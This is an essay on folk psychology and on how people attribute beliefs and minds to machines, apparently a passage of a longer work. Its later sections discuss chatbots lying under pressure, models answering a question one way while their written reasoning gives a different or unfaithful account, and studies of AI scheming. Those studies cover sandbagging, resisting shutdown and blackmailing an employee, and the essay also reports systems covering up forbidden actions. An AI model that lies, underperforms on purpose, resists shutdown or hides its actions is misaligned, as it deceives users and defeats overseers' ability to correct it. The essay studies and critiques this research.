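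Critics have also asked why we shouldn't save phlogiston the same way. Wallace replies that we could, but that nobody has any use for phlogiston now. So the fiction is worth keeping only while it is useful, and Joyce likewise suggests that it might be temporary.

Joyce's main worry is that fictionalism about belief is self-defeating. The fictionalist advises people to make-believe that there are beliefs, or to believe only that there are beliefs according to a story. But making believe and believing are the kind of mental states that the fictionalist says don't exist. Churchland can deny that his theory mentions anyone believing it, but the fictionalist can't make the same reply, because the state of mind she recommends is part of her theory. Fictionalism about numbers or morals doesn't have this problem.

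The fictionalist might say that people should "accept" folk psychology, where acceptance is a real state that falls short of belief. Joyce objects that she would then have to say that people also merely accept that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, so her attitude to folk psychology would no longer be special. He prefers a reply that he develops from Wallace's work. Whenever we would ordinarily say that someone believes something, that person's brain is in some state, B, and whenever we would say that the person is making believe, it is in a different state, M. The fictionalist advises people to be in M instead of B, and she calls M "make-believe" only because no better word exists. She need not identify B with belief, just as we can grant that the women accused of witchcraft may all have had something in common, such as being a threat to the men around them, without concluding that they were witches.

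The reply avoids the contradiction, but it works only if B and M are real and distinct, and if people are in B roughly when we would say they believe and in M roughly when we would say they pretend. The closer this match is, the more B looks like a state that plays the role Jackson and Pettit describe. The women accused of witchcraft were not witches, because witches were supposed to have magical powers and none of the women had them. To argue in the same way that B is not belief, a fictionalist has to name something that beliefs were supposed to have and that B lacks.

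### What there is to be false

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing folk psychology is. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, collects definitions of it as a theory, a body of lore, a set of concepts, an ability and a capacity for pretence, and argues that it is better understood as a practice of explaining people than as an early attempt at science. Whether folk psychology could be false depends on which of these it is.

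Stich and Ravenscroft sort accounts of folk psychology into two groups. On an external account, folk psychology consists of the platitudes that ordinary people assent to, or of a theory that organises them. One such platitude is that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. On an internal account, folk psychology is whatever information the mind uses to produce such judgements and to predict what people will do. This information need not include the platitudes.

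Platitudes can be false, so on an external account the eliminativist has something to attack. But there may be many equally simple ways of organising them into a theory, each with different underlying notions, in which case it is unclear which theory she has to refute. She might also refute a theory that has little to do with how people actually understand one another. Even experts can misstate the platitudes. Carruthers criticises Fodor for saying that people do whatever they believe is necessary to get what they want. But someone who wants to be a famous pianist, and knows she would first have to learn the piano, may never try because she thinks she would not be good enough.

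On an internal account, there may be no statements that could be false. Stich and Ravenscroft borrow a picture from Fodor, in which a little man in the head looks up instructions in a library. To predict people, he might use one book of statements about how minds work and another of rules for applying them, in which case the statements could be false. Or he might have only rules, which can't be true or false. The information might also be stored in a network of connections that nobody could translate into statements.

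People might not need a theory of mind to predict what others will do. According to the simulation theory of Robert Gordon, Alvin Goldman and Paul Harris, they imagine themselves in the other person's place and let their own decision-making run, without acting on the result. Stich once wrote with Shaun Nichols that this theory, if true, would refute eliminativism, because there would be no folk theory to be false. Ravenscroft persuaded him that this was too hasty. People would still assent to the platitudes about beliefs and desires, however they made their predictions, and the platitudes might still be badly wrong. But eliminativists would have to give up the claim that people use a false theory to make those predictions.

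The reflex claim is about a mechanism, so it fits naturally with an internal account. If the mechanism contains only rules, or supplies concepts without a theory, as Leslie's does, then it contains nothing innate that could be true or false. Scientists could not show it to be false, and Carruthers could not say that natural selection had chosen it for being true.

A way of seeing others can give false results even if it involves no theory. A smoke alarm contains no theory of fire, yet it can go off when there is no fire. An onlooker who watches a woman push at a shop door ends up thinking that the woman believes the shop is open, and that thought is either true or false, whatever process produced it.

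## How readily people attribute minds to machines

Machines offer a way to test the part of the reflex claim that is hardest to test on people, that they keep attributing minds even when they know the attribution is false. Psychologists can't persuade a volunteer that her neighbours have no beliefs, but they can tell her how a computer program works and check whether she attributes fewer beliefs and desires to it afterwards.

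The test works best with simple machines. Hardly anyone thinks that a program which rearranges typed sentences has beliefs, so a person who treats it as having them is going against what she knows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder case. A person can know that they are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and still reasonably wonder whether they believe anything. Dennett would say that they do if we can predict their behavior reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance. So someone who understands how ChatGPT works and says that it knows French history may not be contradicting anything she knows.

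### Politeness to a computer

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and used a template to turn the sentence into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", the program could replace "I am" with "you" and ask how long she had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

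The secretary may only have wanted privacy for what she was typing, as she would have for a diary. If so, the story doesn't show that people can see a mind in a machine despite knowing better, though people often tell it for that purpose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who think that the impression of talking to someone disappears quickly with ELIZA but not with large language models. If they are right, the impression is less persistent than the Müller-Lyer illusion, because it depends on how well the program converses.

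Clifford Nass and colleagues tried a more careful test in 1994. A desktop computer presented Stanford students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then reviewed their answers, displaying messages that praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and ten rated it on an identical machine in the next room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People are usually kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way. The program never used the word "I", and the students used computers every day. Nass and Youngme Moon later reported that participants in such studies denied behaving socially towards the computers.

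Nass and Byron Reeves explained such results by evolution. They argued that human brains developed in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people automatically respond to social behaviour as if it came from a person and have to make an effort not to. They wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", and they did not expect age or experience to make any difference. This is close to the reflex claim, although people can be polite to something without attributing beliefs to it, as when they thank a ticket machine out of habit.

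In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no politeness. The average rating was 5.7 in both rooms. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, and the new study had a good chance of detecting a difference a third of that size.

Heyselaar thinks that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new to them. She adds that her participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data. This fits her averages, which both match the rating that the polite students gave in 1994. The 1994 result may also have been a fluke, since it came from so few students. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a follow-up, makes that less likely, because adults under 30 showed no politeness effect but older adults did, particularly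 those aged 43 to 51.

The age difference also complicates the idea that the response fades with familiarity. People in their forties have used computers for longer than people in their twenties, so hours of use alone can't explain why the older group is more polite. The difference may depend on what computers were like when a person first got used to them. Either way, Reeves and Nass were wrong to expect the same response from everyone. *One size fits all?* also found that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards other people, even after the task had been adapted to suit robots.

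### Human likeness, prediction and company

People don't see every machine as human, and they don't see the same machine as human all the time. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three things make people more likely to anthropomorphise, or attribute human characteristics to something that is not human:

- Their knowledge of human beings comes to mind and seems to fit. People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, features such as eyes or a voice can be enough to bring that knowledge to mind.
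- They need to understand the thing and deal with it successfully.
- They lack company.

A chatbot meets the first condition by using language, which until recently people had encountered only in one another. Its users also can't foresee its replies, and it is available at any hour. The theory therefore predicts that people will readily anthropomorphise chatbots, and that lonely people will do so most.

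Designers can make a chatbot seem more human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 users in which a chatbot with a more human design and a more sociable manner got higher ratings for being "humanlike" and on most of the ten qualities measured. But the design had no significant effect on how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. People can evidently find a program more humanlike without attributing more of a mind to it.

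The evidence on loneliness is also mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research in which people who were told they were likely to end up alone ascribed more mind to artificial agents. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) polled 1,000 US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of the least sociable, 27 per cent said AI sometimes seems more reliable or supportive than their friends or family, compared with 13 per cent of the most sociable. But the two groups were about equally likely to say that AI seems to want to keep them talking (27 and 25 per cent). Lonely people may value a chatbot more without being more likely to see desires in it.

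The second condition, the need to predict, implies that learning how a machine works should reduce anthropomorphism only if it gives people another way to predict the machine. Someone who learns how a thermostat works no longer needs to think of it as wanting the room to be warm. But an engineer who knows how a language model works, unlike Dennett's Martians, can't calculate its next answer in her head, so she will often predict it better by asking what it is trying to do.

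Epley and his colleagues also hold that people anthropomorphise first, then correct themselves if they have the knowledge and motivation. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, describe evidence that the order is sometimes reversed. In earlier experiments, Daniel Levin, one of the group, told people that an agent had chosen one of two objects on a table and that someone had then swapped the objects. Anyone who thinks the agent wanted the chosen object should expect it to reach for the object's new position. People expected this much more of a human than of a robot or a computer, and giving the robot a human form made no difference. They were more inclined to attribute a goal to the robot only after paying close attention while it made a series of choices.

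In a related study, the people who answered fastest distinguished most sharply between humans and machines. If knowledge were suppressing an automatic tendency to see minds in machines, answering quickly should have weakened that distinction, as it weakened the physical scientists' resistance to the idea that the ozone layer exists for a purpose. But the researchers did not hurry anyone, and fast responders may differ from slow ones in other ways. The machines in the study also did not hold conversations as chatbots do.

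Baker and colleagues' own experiments suggest another reason why further thought might lead people to attribute more mind to machines. People watched a short video of a robot whose actions might or might not have been intentional, and those who felt more uncertain and conflicted about their answers attributed more mind to it. A machine that does what people think only a mind can do creates such a conflict, and people can resolve it by deciding that the machine has a mind.

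### Knowing, believing and feeling

The most widely cited survey is by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. In 2023 they asked a representative sample of US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does). A third chose 1. The University of Waterloo announced the result in *Is AI conscious?* with the answer "Most people say yes".

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults the same question in the summer of 2024. On the 100-point scale, 43 per cent chose 1. The other 57 per cent allowed some possibility of consciousness, but few people thought it likely, and half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or less.

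Other surveys have found similar results. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, about one in five adults in 2023 thought some AI was already sentient (Pauketat and Manoli, 2024). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives the figures for late 2024. Of 1,099 adults in a nationally representative sample, 17 per cent said that sentient AI exists, 45 per cent said it does not and 38 per cent were not sure.

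People are much more willing to credit chatbots with thinking than with feeling. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate how capable ChatGPT is of 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for ten of these, including knowing, planning, deciding and reasoning, and 12 for the other ten, including fear, hope, guilt and pleasure.

Neither list included believing or wanting, the states that matter for the reflex claim. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked about beliefs and intentions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, 470 US adults without special knowledge of computing rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. The ratings fell into three groups. Cognitive capacities, such as remembering, reasoning and knowing, averaged 4.6, emotional ones 1.8, and bodily ones, such as feeling tired,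 1.1. "Holding beliefs" and "having intentions" were in the emotional group, along with free will and self-awareness, and got low ratings.

On the usual philosophical account, a person who knows that the shop is shut also believes it. The participants apparently thought a language model can know things without holding beliefs. They may have meant "know" as in "my phone knows where I am", which means little more than storing information. Or they may have taken "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, such as religious or political ones. Either way, these ratings can't show whether people think chatbots have the kind of beliefs that explain why the woman crossed the road.

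Researchers could avoid a word like "believes" by asking people to predict what a machine will do. Suppose someone has told a chatbot that the grocer's closes at seven, when it really closes at six, and a customer asks the chatbot whether the shop is open at ten past six. Most people would surely expect it to say yes. But they could predict this from the rule that a program repeats what it has been given, without thinking about its beliefs.

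People who confide in chatbots attribute more to them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the poll of companion users with Elon University, estimates that 27 per cent of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. Of these, 43 per cent agreed that AI understands them as a person, 36 per cent agreed that it cares about their well-being, and 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend. The researchers asked only this group these questions, but even if everyone else had disagreed, about one in ten adult internet users would think that AI cares about them.

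When asked what AI ever "seems" to do, 27 per cent of all companion users ticked the item about wanting to keep them talking, which is the closest the poll comes to asking about desire. Some of them may have been thinking of the companies that profit from long conversations. Because they were asked how AI seems, the figure should also include anyone who had the impression of a desire without believing in it. Twenty-seven per cent is not a large number for people who talk to AI about their feelings, but they were choosing from a list of possible experiences, and people often leave items on such lists unticked.

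Attribution doesn't seem to have risen in these surveys as the models improved, though it should have if fluent conversation triggers it automatically. The share of people who firmly denied that ChatGPT is conscious rose between 2023 and 2024, and the share who thought that sentient AI exists stayed about the same. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their survey with 604 people in August 2025, ratings for cognitive capacities had slipped from 5.6 to 5.2 on the items used both times, and ratings for emotional capacities, including beliefs and intentions, had hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people were getting used to the technology. None of these surveys followed the same individuals over time, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2025.

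### When nobody asks about minds

People tend to reflect when they answer a survey question, and most know that saying a chatbot has feelings may sound foolish. If people attribute minds to machines by reflex, they should show signs of doing so while thinking about something else.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports an experiment in which people wrote down the explanations they would expect from a household robot. They used highly anthropomorphic terms, even for the least human-looking robot. Earlier studies that asked directly about mental capacities had found that people attribute them only to robots above a certain level of human likeness. So people may attribute more when they aren't thinking about whether they should. But the experimenters had described the robot as working by itself around the house and explaining its actions, which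 already suggests that it perceives, plans and pursues goals. Mental terms can also be the shortest way to explain what a machine did, as when a robot vacuum cleaner displays "I stopped because I thought there were stairs."

People's choice of verbs is generally weak evidence that they attribute minds to machines. Players say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because the alternative is to describe its calculations. They would probably withdraw the remark if someone asked whether the program really wants anything, so the remark is more like Joyce's make-believe than like belief.

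People have less control over their brain activity than over their wording. According to Chicago Booth, the brain regions that people use to infer what others are thinking also became active when they considered certain objects. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in such regions rose steadily as robots looked and behaved more like humans. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* describes an experiment in which a smiling robot without a human shape produced very early brain responses similar to those produced by a photograph of a smiling person.

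The response to the smile shows that people process a schematic face much like a real one, which has little to do with beliefs. The studies of whole regions are more relevant, but a region that is active when people think about beliefs may also be active when they think about personality or wonder what kind of thing they are dealing with. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children made up stories with an AI chatbot, with a parent, and with both. Children who were convinced that the AI could see or hear had more activity in one of these regions when they were alone with it, but less when a parent joined in. The researchers suggest that a parent can explain the AI's odd replies, leaving the child with less to work out. If so, the activity reflects the child's effort to make sense of the chatbot, and it falls when less effort is needed.

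The best evidence for the reflex claim would be people attributing a mind to a system while denying that it has one. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review reporting that people consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents that they acknowledge lack them, especially if the agents use language. The reflex claim predicts this pattern, but fictionalists recommend the same practice, and anyone who says that a chess program wants to protect its queen is doing it too. To distinguish a reflex from a voluntary way of speaking, researchers would have to show that people can't stop when they try, or that the attributions affect what people do even when they gain nothing by it.

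Colombatto and colleagues compared people's attributions of mind to ChatGPT with their behaviour. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything slightly less. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to take its advice.

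### Explanation, expertise and long use

Chen and colleagues tested whether explaining language models changes what people attribute to them. Before giving their ratings, some participants watched a video less than five minutes long, while the others watched none. One version of the video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and a third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

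Compared with no video, the companion video raised attributions, even for capacities it had not mentioned, but the machine video did not lower them. Ratings for feelings, beliefs and intentions were already near the bottom of the scale, so the machine video could hardly have lowered those. But ratings for knowing and reasoning were well above the middle, and it did not lower them either. This is what one would expect from the theory of Epley and his colleagues, since the machine video gave people no new way to predict what a language model will say.

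The explanation did affect how people behaved. In the 2025 study, participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious system called Theta, and half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People went along with 85 per cent of the consistent answers and 62 per cent of the contradictory ones. Those who had seen the machine video went along with only 57 per cent of the contradictory ones. An explanation can evidently make people more careful with a system without changing how they describe its abilities.

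According to *The Embodied Hijack*, people still perceive minds in artificial systems after researchers have told them that the systems are artificial. But users of ChatGPT already know that it is artificial, so they learn nothing new from such a disclaimer. A stronger disclaimer would be that the system has no beliefs or feelings, but people would have to accept this on authority, since knowing how the system works does not settle whether it is true.

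In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median answer was 1 per cent among researchers and 5 per cent among the public. Researchers put the likelihood by 2100 at 70 per cent, and the public put it at 60 per cent.

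The two groups differed more about what performance shows. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no such task for which a majority of the researchers agreed. Expertise seems to make people less likely to infer what a system feels from what it can do, which is a change in how they reason and not only in how they talk. But expertise does not always prevent that inference. In 2022 a Google engineer declared that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient, and *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* attributes the claim to the way LaMDA discussed emotions, morality and itself. Nobody has surveyed AI researchers in the same way about beliefs and desires, which many of them mention freely when describing what their systems do.

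The effect of long use is harder to establish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more of a mind they attributed to it. Use may have increased attribution, or people who found ChatGPT more like a person may have used it more. Pauketat and colleagues compared their national sample with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit volunteers. In the Prolific sample, 64 per cent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent nationally, yet only 11 per cent thought that sentient AI exists. Greater exposure to AI does not explain this low figure, because within the two samples people with more exposure tended to see more mind in AI.

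What happens while people use a language model probably matters more than how long they use it. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study in which reading as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute more to it. Chen and colleagues found that people attributed less after Theta gave them a few contradictory answers, although an explanation of the mechanism had not had that effect. People who had seen the companion video and then used Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who had not yet used it. The tool video's viewers showed a similar drop.

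These results count against the idea that knowledge changes only what people say. Young adults denied being polite to a desktop computer, and they also gave it the same rating in both rooms. Explaining language models to people changed how they used contradictory answers, but not what they said about the models. Still, knowledge doesn't remove the response. Users of AI companions know they are talking to a program, yet more than a third say it cares about them.

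Knowledge seems instead to make people less willing to attribute mental states to machines. It reduces attributions of feelings and consciousness most, and has much less effect on attributions of knowledge, reasoning and goals, which few people have been given a reason to think are mistaken. Attributions also rise and fall with how a system behaves, as one would expect if people were judging it on the evidence. It is less clear whether people who deny that a machine has a mental state are suppressing an impulse to attribute one. A timed test like Shtulman's could measure whether people hesitate before denying that a chatbot wants something. Levin's fastest responders drew the sharpest line between humans and machines, which suggests that, at least for robots, there may have been little impulse to suppress.

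## What this means for interpreting AI behaviour

At ten past six, the woman who wants milk asks the grocer's chatbot whether the shop is open. It answers that the shop is open until seven. She crosses the road and finds the door locked, because the shop shut at six.

The false answer has at least four possible explanations. The chatbot may believe that the shop shuts at seven, perhaps because someone gave it last summer's hours. It may be lying, if it has the right hours but also instructions never to turn a customer away. It may be playing a cheerful shop assistant who always has good news. Or it may have no belief about the hours and have produced "seven" because many shops close then.

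### Telling the four explanations apart

An investigator could reword the question, remove whatever might encourage a false answer, or look inside the model. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with those. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the model is processing, say, a true statement or a false one. The four explanations predict different results:

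| Explanation | After rewording | Without the incentive | In the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes the shop is open | Same answer, and advice to match, such as that there is no hurry | Same answer | "Open until seven" resembles statements the model treats as true |
| It is lying | Same answer while the pressure lasts | It says the shop is shut | "Shut at six" resembles a true statement even as the chatbot denies it |
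| It is playing a character | Whatever the character would say | Same answer unless the character changes | Unclear, since they might reflect the facts or the character's view of them |
| It has no belief | The answer varies with the wording or from one attempt to the next | The answer still varies | No settled closing time before the chatbot produces one |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a procedure that combines the first two tests. Researchers put a model under pressure to state a falsehood, then ask it about the same matter three times without the pressure. If the three answers agree but contradict what the model said under pressure, they count it as lying. If the answers conflict, they count it as having no belief. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the test has more than 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure, and even the leading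 models readily lied. In one kind of pressure, the model's instructions contain the facts but encourage it to tell the user something else, as the grocer's might.

This procedure can't distinguish lying from playing a character. Instructions to please every customer also describe a character, and a chatbot playing that character would give the false answer while in character and the true answer when it stopped playing the part.

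Rewording a question can help show whether a model believes its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, put 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions to 15 models. The two questions in a pair compare the same things in opposite orders, so one answer should be yes and the other no. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also said no in 126 of 200. Someone who believed that the river was further north wouldn't do this, and the model had no apparent reason to lie. It had the relevant facts, because in answering the first question it had placed the two in different hemispheres. The researchers suspect that models lean towards "yes" or "no"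 on certain forms of question, whatever the facts.

Such contradictions are much rarer in some models than in others. They appeared in 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only two pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned briefly before answering. So the no-belief explanation will fit some false answers and not others, and investigators have to test for it case by case.

An observer who hasn't thought about this will probably say that the chatbot thought the shop was open, because people ordinarily assume that speakers believe what they assert. If she then hears that the owner told it never to turn a customer away, she will probably say that it lied. The other two explanations are less likely to occur to her, because their human counterparts are rare. People don't usually give out opening hours while playing a character, and someone who makes up a closing time knows they are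 guessing. People in surveys give chatbots low ratings for "holding beliefs", but someone can say "it thought the shop was open" without having considered whether chatbots hold beliefs.

### When a model gives its reasons

When people explain a chatbot as if it were a person, they bring in further assumptions, including that the reasons a speaker gives are the ones that led to her answer. This matters in practice because many models now write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model did what it did.

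Gemini's reasoning about the river and the salt flat looked plausible both times. It compared hemispheres for one question and argued for the other that "south of" means little when two places are on different continents. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes changed the facts instead so that the same answer came out, for example by giving the same film different release dates in different replies. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts, but that wouldn't explain why probes could partly detect the bias in the activations before the reasoning began.

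Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of written reasoning matters. They stopped a model just before a step, let it continue many times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They then did the same from just after the step. If V is the probability before the step and Q is the probability after it, the importance of the step is

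A = Q − V.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. This left the probability unchanged, so A was zero. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent, so A was about 0.42. The two remarks look equally important in the text. When other language models tried to identify the important steps from the text alone, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but well below what the measurements would have allowed.

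How closely the written reasoning reflects the model's process also depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict two large models' final answers from their activations. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from the activations and the text at much the same rate. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the text on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. A shop's closing time is a matter of recall, so a long deliberation about it would probably not reflect how the model reached its answer.

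In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as thinking. In one of their group's experiments, small models learned to find routes through mazes from examples that included the steps of a search algorithm. When the group instead paired each maze with the steps for a different one, the trained models found routes just as well or better. The steps evidently helped in some way other than by describing how to solve the maze. The group also argues that a model which writes "aha" has had no sudden insight, because the only change in the model is that its text is one word longer.

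The maze experiments show that written steps can improve answers without explaining them, but not that this happens in large chat models, which train on human writing. Boppana and colleagues found evidence that "aha" can reflect a change in the model. Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost entirely in responses where the probes also recorded large shifts in the model's leaning, although the words and the shifts did not reliably coincide. A comparison cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) also found that reasoning models disclose what influenced them considerably more often than models without reasoning training, though it tested only one kind of influence.

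Even a stated reason that actually produced the answer can mislead the reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which models had to stay faithful to a source text. In 65 per cent of its reasoning passages, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone reading only the reasoning would find it responsible and miss that the model had replaced its task with a different one.

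People are also unreliable about their own reasons, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, but we have long experience of judging when to trust other people's explanations and almost none of judging when to trust models'. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

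### One speaker or many

People also assume they are dealing with the same speaker from one conversation to the next. If the woman complained to a human shop assistant about the locked door, she would expect him to remember it the next day, or at least to believe the same thing about the opening hours. A chat model may carry on thousands of conversations at once, and it starts each one afresh unless its developers have given it some form of memory.

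In a 2023 article, *Role play with large language models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested a different picture, in which a chat model plays characters and at any moment is compatible with many of them. In twenty questions, one of their examples, a human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model can play without settling on an object, so if someone reruns its last turn, it may reveal a different object that also fits every earlier answer. An observer who said that the model had been thinking of a particular object all along would be wrong, even though the game would have looked normal.

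Measurements of activations give this picture some support. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mainly affected what the conversation was about, while general knowledge mostly stayed the same. So if a probe shows that the grocer's chatbot treats "shut at six" as true, that result may no longer hold after the chatbot has spent 20 minutes insisting that the shop is open.

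Playing a part normally requires a player, which is a difficulty for the role-play account. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen hates to hear a bard speak out of turn. Roberta wants to keep the game going and enjoy it, and has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. If a chatbot plays a shop assistant in this sense, it needs beliefs and desires of its own, and we still have to ask whether it has them. Shanahan and his co-authors avoid this problem by denying that there is any agent behind the characters, but that makes "role play" a metaphor.

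Critics have also questioned whether the distinction still applies if the role never ends. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that training can make a model realise a character rather than merely play it. Roberta stops playing the Queen when she goes home, so her friends can compare her with the role. If a model behaved as the same assistant in every conversation, nobody could make that comparison, and there would be little reason to insist that the assistant's beliefs were only pretended. But models' behaviour varies with their instructions, so which description fits better depends partly on how stable a particular model is.

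The game also shows a limit to arguments from prediction. The other player, Callum, knows what the Queen is like and what she wants, so he can use folk psychology to predict that she will snap at his bard, even though she doesn't exist. Dennett could answer that the pattern in her behaviour is real but brief, and that it depends on Roberta. Someone who predicts a chatbot equally well still has to find out whether the pattern belongs to the model or only to the role it is playing in this conversation.

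### Apes, actors and scheming

When someone blackmails a colleague, we conclude that she is the sort of person who would do it again. The same inference about AI systems is behind much of the concern over "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. After similar successes by others, many researchers thought by 1978 that they were close to talking with apes. Then Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, recorded and counted Nim's signs and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. One "sentence"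 of 16 signs consisted entirely of demands for an orange. The researchers had lived with their animals, wanted the project to succeed and had never worked out how often an impressive combination of signs would occur by chance.

Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theory, and language that presupposes beliefs and goals. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer questions wrongly if a right answer could reveal dangerous information. The models did so, which may show only that they follow instructions. In other studies, researchers gave a model a goal, then told it to shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted. The group suggests testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as instructions to recommend one dessert and information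 that another is better. Nobody would call a model dangerous for wavering between desserts.

The most famous example is a test in which a model discovers that an employee is having an affair and blackmails him to further its goal. The scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure. An Anthropic researcher told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a legitimate reason to run a demonstration, but the result doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

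Summerfield's group adds that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. The comparison is a useful warning against inferring desires from behaviour. It is less reassuring about the behaviour itself, because an AI agent with access to an email account can send real threats even if it is only playing a role.

The evidence has also changed since 2025. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Critics can therefore no longer complain that scheming appears only in invented scenarios, but it is still unclear whether a model that hides what it did has a lasting aim or is reacting to its situation. Lindsey also writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If good dispositions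 fail to carry over, bad ones may too, so a single incident is a good reason to look for others but an uncertain guide to what a model will do elsewhere.

### Whether a model can meet the standards for belief

Attributing beliefs to a machine may be more than loose talk, though those who warn against over-reading sometimes write as if it could not be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of what makes an inner state represent something. Depending on the theory, the state must carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection.

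Their main example is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers could use probes to determine from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That alone might show only that a probe can work out the position from the moves. But when researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the model chose moves that suited the altered board, so it was evidently using something that represented the board.

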